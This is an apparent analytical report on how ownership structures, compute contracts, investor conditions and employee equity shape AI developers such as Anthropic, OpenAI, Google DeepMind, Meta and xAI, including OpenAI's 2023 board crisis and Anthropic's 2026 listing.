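Reuters gives an example of what this has meant for safety. For years, shareholder activists used Meta's annual meetings to press the company on child safety, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about child safety. Outside shareholders had a financial reason to care about the issue, but they couldn't win a vote. If they could have, the company might have acted earlier and paid less.

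On October 21, 2026, Meta announced a dividend of new non-voting Class C shares. Existing shareholders will have twice as many shares, half of them without votes, so Zuckerberg and others can sell or give away the non-voting half and keep the same voting power. A shareholder challenged the plan in a Delaware court within a week. The Legal 500 expects Meta to do better than Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders face a challenge in the same court for trying to add to their control seven years after listing, because Meta's charter already gave Zuckerberg his votes. Courts will examine changes in who holds power, but they are much less likely to second-guess a product decision.

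Control is even more concentrated at SpaceX, which owns xAI, because Musk has a larger majority of the votes and shareholders have less scope to sue. He can outvote everyone else, whether he wants more caution or less. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders must agree before they can use their special share, so one reckless or frightened founder can't do much.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who reports to a board that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can replace. Neither founder has held an executive job at Alphabet since 2019. Each has roughly a quarter of the votes, so they have a majority only when they agree. This makes control less concentrated at Alphabet than at Meta, and Alphabet's managers have more freedom in practice than the founders' share of the votes suggests.

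DeepMind tried to get some independence. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. A subsidiary can ask its parent for a trust or a foundation, but the parent can refuse. If Hassabis held back a model and Pichai wanted it released, Hassabis could only try to persuade him or resign.

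### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in 2023, and they owed no duty to investors to increase profits. On November 17, four of them removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody disputed that they had the legal power to do so. They also removed the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

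Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned that the board had fired Altman only moments before the public did. By Monday it had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and had told OpenAI's staff there would be jobs for them too. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers that ran its models, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI inside Microsoft.

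Other investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back, and some looked into suing. Their legal case was weak because they had invested in a company that warned them in its documents that the mission came first, and their leverage came from the next round of funding.

OpenAI's staff did the most to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it, although he was one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the lack of explanation must have influenced them as well.

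Altman was chief executive again by the following Wednesday, and all but one of the directors who had voted against him left the board. But Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that the investigators attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

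OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make 700 employees stay. If nearly everyone had left, the board would have controlled only a name, some contracts and a set of models that Microsoft could also use. This would have done little to keep AI safe, because the same people would have carried on the same work at a company with ordinary shareholders.

Some of the safety staff left anyway. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He then joined Anthropic.

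The 2023 episode is good evidence that a board can't override everyone at once, but much weaker evidence that it can't win a narrower dispute, such as a three-month delay after a failed test. The directors tried something far more drastic when they removed a popular leader with one vague reason and no lasting successor ready. A committee that held back a model could show the staff the test results, and nobody would have to choose between employers. Most employees would probably complain and start on the fix. But if the committee stopped one model after another, or if Altman publicly disagreed with it, the staff and investors could put the same pressure on the board as before.

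Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. A spokesperson told the press that the trust couldn't remove the chief executive or any other employee and would elect only directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. This was meant to reassure, and it fairly describes the trust's limits. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible. TheWrap expected Anthropic to be more stable than OpenAI but not immune, and noted that Anthropic's directors would have to balance their duties to shareholders against the wishes of the trustees who had chosen them.

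### Do such arrangements drift towards profit?

In a 2023 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Tallarita argued that even creative structures will struggle against the profit motive when a company needs as much cash as OpenAI does. A student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), applied Hart and Zingales's idea to AI developers. In the original version, a bidder buys out shareholders who each feel too small to be responsible. The note argues that AI developers can drift from their missions without a bidder, because they can't do without employees who are paid in shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders", and these employees care more about profit than the mission calls for. It concludes that drift may be inevitable.

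The events of 2023 fit this account well. It also explains how OpenAI's staff could have influence without any votes. Fried and Reiter, who summarise the argument, add other ways that commercial interests can prevail. Venture capitalists pay in instalments and can attach conditions to the next one. Large technology companies can use their position as suppliers. A founder whom the company can't replace may refuse to go along.

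Anthropic's prospectus shows less drift than this predicts, or a different kind. Investors had the most to offer at the listing, yet the new structure gives them less say than before and gives the founders more. This protects the mission if the founders' views stay as they are, but if their views change, nothing in the new share structure will stop them from acting on their new views, as long as the seventh director agrees.

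Fried and Reiter worry instead that the guardians of a mission will do too much. They found only one company that had tried such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the licence of the company's Israeli partner wouldn't be renewed.

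Counter-boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. The directors had therefore hurt the owner and brought about the sales they wanted to end. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and see it at OpenAI too, where the attempt to protect safety ended with most of the directors gone and leading safety researchers leaving to start competitors.

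Two cases are limited evidence. Unilever lost billions in market value during the dispute, but a company that size can lose billions for other reasons. Fried also disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The warning still seems sound in one respect, because guardians who act without allies can lose the powers they were trying to use. It also gives Anthropic's founders and staff a reason to keep a way to overrule the trustees. Investors will put in more money if they believe that five trustees can't wreck the company, and a company with more money can afford longer delays.

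The case for these structures is that managers who don't fear their shareholders can refuse their demands. Anthropic, for example, chose not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, so that it could use its computers for research and safety. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic also restricted a powerful model for some months after testing the model's hacking ability. Gadinis credits this decision partly to the agreement between founders and trust, and notes that the company believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time.

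All of these decisions predate the listing, and the trust did not have to overrule anyone in any of them. They are evidence about the founders' preferences. It is still unknown whether the trust would make a difference if those preferences changed, because it has never publicly used its power against the founders.

The power to refuse investors also doesn't make a developer careful. Zuckerberg has plenty of that power, and he used it to turn down shareholders who asked for more protection of children. Musk has even more. A structure that keeps investors out leaves decisions to the insiders, so its value depends on who they are. At Anthropic, they are seven founders who have to agree among themselves and can't easily remove the trust's three directors. At OpenAI, they are a handful of people, most of whom sit on both boards.

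Fried and Reiter point out that guardians at one or two developers can't escape the race either. If a rival without guardians took much of the $3 billion during the three months, the directors who had voted to wait would find it harder to win the same vote next time.

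## What do AI developers owe the people who fund them?

Directors who hold back a model can ignore investors who have no votes, but suppliers, investors and employees can still make the delay expensive without a seat on the board. AI developers buy computing power years in advance, and they have to pay their suppliers even if a model is delayed. Some of their investors pay in instalments that depend on what the company does next, and their employees expect to sell their shares one day.

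### Paying for computing power in advance

Anthropic's spending commitments, nearly all of them long-term contracts for computing capacity, had grown to $900.9 billion by its filing of November 10, 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The company must pay $70.7 billion of this by the end of September 2027, and the payments continue until 2045.

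The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft oblige Anthropic to pay "regardless of usage". For example, it has agreed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of about $1.4 billion a month. If it used an average of only $1 billion of capacity a month, it would still owe Google about $400 million a month for unused capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes the rule from a draft of the prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference".

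Anthropic accepts these terms because it expects demand for advanced AI to exceed the supply of computing power. Reserving too little is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, customers wanted more than Anthropic's contracts could supply, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million.

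A single contract can take a large share of a developer's income. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX in data centres that SpaceX built for its own AI work, and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in October 2026 was running at $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month, so this contract would take about 46% of it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion in June 2026, enough to cover about 42 months of payments to SpaceX if Anthropic had no revenue and no other expenses.

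Anthropic or SpaceX can leave their contract on 90 days' notice after its initial periods end in January and March 2027. Leaving would then cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion in final payments, far less than the $120.5 billion it might otherwise pay by 2029. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are more binding, because they generally let it cancel only if the supplier seriously breaks the terms.

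### What a delay costs

Suppose two developers each delay a model for three months and lose $3 billion of sales. One rents chips by the month and can return some, saving 40 cents for each dollar of lost sales, so the delay costs it $1.8 billion. The other has agreed to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, so the delay costs it the full $3 billion.

The second developer still benefits from its spending, because it can use the spare chips for other work. Anthropic spent only $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude. If it held back a model, it could use the spare chips to run safety tests at almost no extra cost, or to sell more of its older models.

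Anthropic could also easily afford one delay of this size, since $3 billion is about 2% of the cash it held in June. A long slowdown would be much harder to afford. Infobae reports that Anthropic has committed to pay suppliers $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with $69.8 billion due in the first year. The rest averages about $116 billion a year. If sales stayed at October's rate of $81 billion a year, Anthropic would owe suppliers about $35 billion a year more than it earned in sales, before paying any staff.

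The gap could be smaller, because $213.8 billion of the total is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. If all of that were due between late 2027 and 2030 and Anthropic did not have to pay it, the average bill would drop to about $50 billion a year. Anthropic could then manage without growth, though it would have little left for anything else.

These contracts also complicate proposals for the whole industry to slow down, such as the one Amodei made in September 2026. If every developer slowed at once, Anthropic wouldn't lose customers to faster rivals, but it would still owe its suppliers the same minimum payments. Compute commitments resemble debt in this way, and debt has been associated with higher injury rates in other industries. Suppliers could agree to postpone payments as part of an industry-wide slowdown, but many of them borrowed to buy the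 chips and have their own loans to repay.

### Suppliers that lend

Anthropic can also borrow from its suppliers. A March 2026 deal lets it issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, to cover its equipment lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a report in *Fortune*, gives the interest rate as 9%. If Anthropic misses the agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

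If Anthropic missed the conditions on $10 billion of these notes, its annual interest would rise from $900 million to $1.3 billion. If Broadcom converted the notes, it would get shares worth about $11.8 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the extra $1.8 billion. A delayed model could therefore make borrowing more expensive just when Anthropic had less income. But Anthropic doesn't have to issue the notes, and the money from its listing gives it less reason to.

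A separate deal gives Broadcom a financial stake in Anthropic's ability to pay. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will spend $63 billion on Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom could lose up to about $43 billion, so it has good reason to worry about anything that might stop Anthropic's sales, including a serious accident.

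Convertible notes also make Anthropic's reported losses a poor guide to its business. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of that was a charge for the rising value of its notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss was only about $1.3 billion. Similarly, when the invented company Tarn's share price tripled, its $5 million note became worth $15 million. Tarn would report a $10 million loss, although it had paid nobody and its prospects had improved.

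### Conditions on the money

On March 31, 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI (*Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI was to receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI hadn't completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances. A waterfall is the order in which investors collect their share of a company's profits. So $20 billion depended on a reorganisation that two state attorneys general could have challenged in court.

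Other investors asked for this before SoftBank did. Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of 2024 won the right to take their money back if the company didn't convert to a for-profit business within two years, according to insider.gr's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in October 2025. On December 26, SoftBank paid $22.5 billion, bringing its own contribution under the deal to $30 billion. Other investors supplied another $11 billion. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) puts its stake in OpenAI at about 11%.

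OpenAI had proposed the plan before SoftBank agreed its terms, so SoftBank's condition didn't create it. But the condition meant that OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if the talks dragged on. This probably also helped the attorneys general, because it gave OpenAI a strong reason to accept their demands on safety and on the nonprofit's control. The condition concerned how OpenAI shared its profits, and SoftBank paid even though the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board.

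Amazon's conditions on its $50 billion investment in OpenAI mattered less than they might have. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* cites a report that the last $35 billion might depend on a stock market listing or on an undefined milestone in developing artificial general intelligence. But Lee (2026) reports in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* that Amazon had paid in full by early August 2026, when OpenAI still hadn't listed. Altman therefore put none of Amazon's money at risk when he postponed the listing in September, a choice that would have been much harder if Amazon had still been holding back $35 billion until OpenAI listed.

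Anthropic has similar arrangements. In April 2026, Google committed $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to Nolan (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a deal with Amazon that month for $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion on milestones. Delaying a model puts the milestone money at risk if the milestones are sales targets, but may not if they concern the construction of data centres.

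An investor could also reward caution by making an instalment depend on an independent safety audit. The funding conditions that have become public concern profits, stock market listings, revenue and equipment.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders and rivals

A strategic investor is one that is also the developer's supplier, customer or competitor. The table shows how much these roles overlap for Anthropic's largest suppliers.

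| Company | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Can Anthropic leave early? | Investment in Anthropic | Builds rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract | About 13.7% after the listing | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract | About 14.7% after the listing | Yes |
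| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract or doesn't deliver | Committed up to $5 billion in 2025 | Yes |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Only after a default | Joined the private share sale alongside the listing | No |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | None disclosed | Yes |

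Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they can't elect directors or block a merger in an ordinary vote. In 2025, before the listing, Google could own no more than 15% of the company and couldn't send even a silent observer to board meetings, Data Center Dynamics reported. An observer would have heard early about matters such as a failed test.

Non-voting shares don't limit an investor's power as a supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the computers that Anthropic needs and also resell its models. The draft prospectus warns that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with Anthropic's, and that its business could suffer if a supplier cut off its computing power or raised the price.

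An investor that also sells computing to an AI developer might not push for a quick release. If a three-month delay reduced Anthropic's value by $3 billion, Amazon's stake would fall by about $440 million. But Amazon would still collect an average of at least $11 billion a year under its computing contract, because Anthropic pays the minimum whether or not it releases anything. Amazon also sells its own models, which might gain customers during the delay. It would probably care more about Anthropic moving its work to Google's chips than about a delay.

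SpaceX has more direct leverage because it can also end its agreements with Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the SpaceX prospectus about training a new version of its Grok model at Colossus II, one of the two sites where SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic. If SpaceX wanted those chips for Grok, it could take them back with 90 days' notice once the agreements' initial periods end. Anthropic's dependence has grown quickly. The first agreements, in May 2026, were worth $1.25 billion a month, and the price at full capacity is now about two and a half times that.

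AI developers often receive investment through deals that also commit them to buy from an investor. The developer gets money now but owes a larger fixed amount later. When Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over eight years. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*.

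The suppliers also own parts of each other. Google held $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock in July 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*, so it has money in xAI and Anthropic as well as its own laboratory. Amazon has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Amazon therefore gain less than most investors when one developer beats the others.

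### OpenAI's private investors

OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025. Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based compensation. Because OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing, it had to cover such losses with private funding.

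That autumn OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion as AI shares fell. The first investors to pay included Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* cites a CNBC report that the round raised $15 billion. That would cover about four months of operating losses at the third quarter's rate, although OpenAI also had money left from the $122 billion that investors committed in March.

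As a private company, OpenAI has had no daily share price, and investors who can't easily sell have a reason to be patient. It can also explain problems to investors privately. For example, it could show a failed test to ten large investors under a confidentiality agreement, whereas American rules generally stop a listed company from giving important news to only some shareholders.

But staying private didn't shield OpenAI from the stock market, since investors cut its valuation when listed AI companies lost value. It also remained under pressure to earn more. In February 2026, it began showing adverts in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). It also cut prices to win business customers from Anthropic. In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month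 earlier. A listed company that did this would have faced a sudden fall in its share price and probably lawsuits. OpenAI instead had to persuade a much smaller group of investors to keep funding it.

SoftBank is the most important of these funders. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It then arranged a $40 billion loan, mainly to pay for this investment, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*.

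SoftBank's policy in 2025 was to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its investments in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. An investor with holdings of 100 and debt of 25 would reach the 35% limit if the holdings fell to about 71. It would then have to sell something or stop investing. A lower valuation for OpenAI therefore matters more to SoftBank than to an investor without loans, and SoftBank's lenders have reason to watch OpenAI too. Staying private seems to have concentrated the pressure on OpenAI more than it reduced it.

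OpenAI also gave Microsoft 20% of its revenue and the right to resell its models in return for an early investment, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*. On those terms, Microsoft would receive $2 billion from a quarter with $10 billion of sales, even if OpenAI lost money. An investor with a share of revenue gains from every extra sale, however much it costs to make, while a shareholder has to wait for profits.

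### Staff who are paid in shares

AI developers compete for a small number of researchers and pay them largely in shares. At a private company, those shares are worth little to an employee until the company arranges a sale. In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Staff had to hold their shares for two years before selling.

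In the next sale, in August 2026, OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its own money on shares, whereas outside investors had bought the shares in the two previous sales (Walter 2026, *OpenAI-Aktie*). The $7 billion was almost half of what OpenAI raised that autumn, so keeping staff happy has become a significant cost. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026 (Wilson 2026, *AI liquidity*).

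An employee with $10 million of shares would lose $200,000 on paper if delaying a model reduced the company's value by 2%. Many would accept that loss if there were a good reason for the delay. Losing the chance to sell at all is much worse, and OpenAI's staff faced that possibility when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. A stock market listing should weaken this pressure, because once any initial restrictions end, employees can sell on most days instead of depending on a single sale. But they can also see how each piece of bad news affects their wealth.

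A company can also use shares to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises.

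Terms like these suppress safety warnings from researchers who have just resigned, who often know more than any outsider and have less to lose than colleagues who stay. The terms also become a stronger deterrent as a company's valuation rises. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion in early 2024 and $852 billion two years later. Before allowing for new shares, a stake worth $1 million at the first valuation would have been worth almost $10 million at the second, so a critic would have lost far more money by speaking.

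### Funding from a parent or a founder

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are funded by their parents' profits, so no outside investor sets them milestones. Google also owns many of its chips and data centres. If DeepMind held back a model, Google could rent the spare capacity to other companies, including Anthropic, as SpaceX already does. A delay is therefore less expensive for a developer like DeepMind than for one that has to pay for chips it doesn't need.

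Even Google's profits may not cover everything it wants to build. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that the company announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI. But if its models disappointed, its advertising and other businesses would help it repay investors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have little to sell except AI.

A laboratory that relies on one parent company is at risk if the parent loses patience, because the parent can close it without finding a buyer or persuading other investors. In July 2026, Amazon closed a laboratory that developed AI agents, less than two years after opening it. Managers know this can happen, so they may want to impress the parent with frequent releases, just as a start-up wants to impress its investors.

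DeepSeek had the fewest obligations while it relied on the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. He could delay a model for a year without explaining himself to anyone, or release one that had failed its tests. This freedom depended on DeepSeek spending no more than his fund could afford. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), the company was close to completing a $12 billion funding round by October 2026, so Liang may soon have to answer to investors.

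## How have AI developers responded to market signals?

Long contracts stop a developer from cutting back quickly, but its managers still decide how much more to build, what to charge and when to release a model. Three market signals affect these decisions: the cost of capital (the return investors demand), customer demand and rivals' releases. In the autumn of 2026, investors were selling AI shares while customers wanted more computing power than suppliers had. Most of the largest developers kept building, regardless of who controlled them.

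### Spending plans when AI shares fell

The selling spread on October 22, 2026, when Meta fell 7% and SpaceX 9%, according to The Standard's *Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favorites* (2026). A week later, Alphabet's market value fell by about $500 billion in one day. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the combined loss of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $900 billion. The Philadelphia index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Investors doubted that AI spending would pay off soon, and higher interest rates were making it more expensive to finance.

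The table shows how much each company planned to invest in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. The forecasts come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Company | Who controls it | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October | Share price after October results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No controlling shareholder | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | Down 7% |
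| Alphabet | Two founders | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | Down about 13% |
| Meta | One founder | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | Down 7% |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | Almost unchanged |

Microsoft, whose outside shareholders have the votes to replace the board, was the only company to cut its plan. But it blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late. Amazon's shareholders could also replace their board, and Amazon cut nothing. Even if ownership had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that the one company to cut was Microsoft.

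The forecasts are also a weak test because the companies gave them early in the sell-off, with about two months of the year left. Alphabet had already spent $132 billion by the end of September. Plans for 2027 are more informative. Alphabet said its spending would "increase significantly" and Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more". SpaceX planned to raise its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. By mid-November, analysts were trimming their forecasts for the industry, according to Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026). The companies could still lower their own plans when they set detailed budgets.

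A fall in a share price doesn't always mean that investors want less spending. Alphabet's shares fell furthest of the four, even though it hadn't changed its spending plan. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Alphabet's search advertising had its slowest growth in five quarters, and that an executive admitted the company earned less from searches that use its AI Mode. An investor could sell on that news and still think Google should spend more on AI, to keep people from moving to ChatGPT.

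### Raising the money differently

The companies changed their financing more than their investment plans. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were short by $45.2 billion, Finance.ua reports, and had to cover the gap with savings or outside money. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of shares and similar securities.

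Meta planned to raise up to $95 billion by selling stock (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock*). It would raise $35 billion at once, partly from securities that turn into ordinary shares in 2029, and up to $60 billion by selling shares gradually from early 2027. The chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were interested in buying up to $5 billion of the shares.

Meta sold 40 million shares at $625 each, or $25 billion, a few days after its share price fell (EconoTimes, *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share*, 2026). The sale diluted existing owners by about 1.6%, since Meta has about 2.5 billion shares. If the price had been 10% lower, Meta would have had to issue another 4.4 million shares to raise the same amount, less than 0.2% of the company. A falling share price therefore makes raising money only slightly more expensive for a company this large.

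Higher borrowing costs affect smaller companies more. The yield on unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached 15% in October. A bank analyst thought CoreWeave would need to raise $20 billion to meet its promises to customers. Interest on that amount would be $3 billion a year at 15%, compared with $1.6 billion at 8%.

Nebius, a listed rival of CoreWeave, raised its 2026 investment plan in November from $20–25 billion to about $27 billion. Its shares fell nearly 12% before the market opened that day, though it had also said that revenue would be at the low end of its forecast, according to CNA's *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (2026). Nebius expected customers' prepayments and loans secured on its contracts to cover 75% to 85% of its 2027 spending, which would let it ignore its share price for longer than a company without such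 funding.

### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic went ahead with its listing while other AI companies were postponing theirs to 2027. It first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised at most $64 billion, but sold 980 million at $83, for $81.3 billion. The banks then used an option to buy more shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same price.

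Investors had asked for seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale, according to Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*. Anthropic therefore responded to demand for its own shares, which its banks could see, rather than to the fall in other companies' shares. OpenAI was selling shares privately that autumn and had to lower its target. Both companies took what investors would give them, so the difference between them may reflect their prospects more than whether they sold shares publicly or privately.

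| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 |
| November 19, opening price | $111.50 |
| November 19, close | $97.17 |
| November 24, close | $81.91 |

Anthropic's shares closed below their offer price on their fourth day of trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* notes that SpaceX's shares took 22 trading days to fall below theirs, and Facebook's took two. By November 24, investors who bought Anthropic at the offer price had lost about 1%, and those who bought at the opening price had lost about 27%. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought Anthropic had raised too much. But Anthropic kept the money, and a company that sells its shares at a high price has responded well to the price of capital, even if the buyers regret it.

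In Stein's model of short-termism, a company about to sell shares has a reason to make its current earnings look good. Anthropic instead accepted an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, the last quarter that buyers could examine before the listing, because it bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. Without that expense, and with the same sales, it would have had an operating profit of about $4.4 billion.

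But the extra capacity helped revenue grow by 47% in three months, to $16.96 billion. Investors who value a young company by its growth would have cared more about that than about the loss. Anthropic may have resisted pressure to look profitable, or responded to pressure to show growth.

Anthropic's share price will continue to matter. Mascarenhas and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs expects the company to spend more cash than it earns in every year until 2030. Anthropic has enough money to avoid another share sale for a while, but a long fall in the price would make the next sale more expensive and reduce the value of its staff's shares.

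### Meta in 2022 and 2025

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled the company through two falls in its share price. Investors couldn't outvote him either time, but he cut spending after one of them.

In 2022 Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value. That October Altimeter Capital, a shareholder, published an open letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff, investment in data centres and spending on virtual reality. In November Meta announced it would lay off about 11,000 people. It then cancelled several data centre projects and lowered its planned investment for 2023 from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion (Meta, 2023).

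Zuckerberg met only some of investors' demands. He cut back on data centres, which Meta said it could now build more cheaply, but kept funding virtual reality, the project that many shareholders liked least. Meta's virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $13.2 billion in the first nine months of 2025 (Meta, 2025).

In October 2025 Meta said its investment would grow much more in 2026 than it had in 2025, and its shares fell 11% the next day. This time Zuckerberg didn't cut anything, and three months later the company planned to spend $115–135 billion in 2026, at least 60% more than the $70–72 billion it had expected to spend in 2025 (Meta, 2026).

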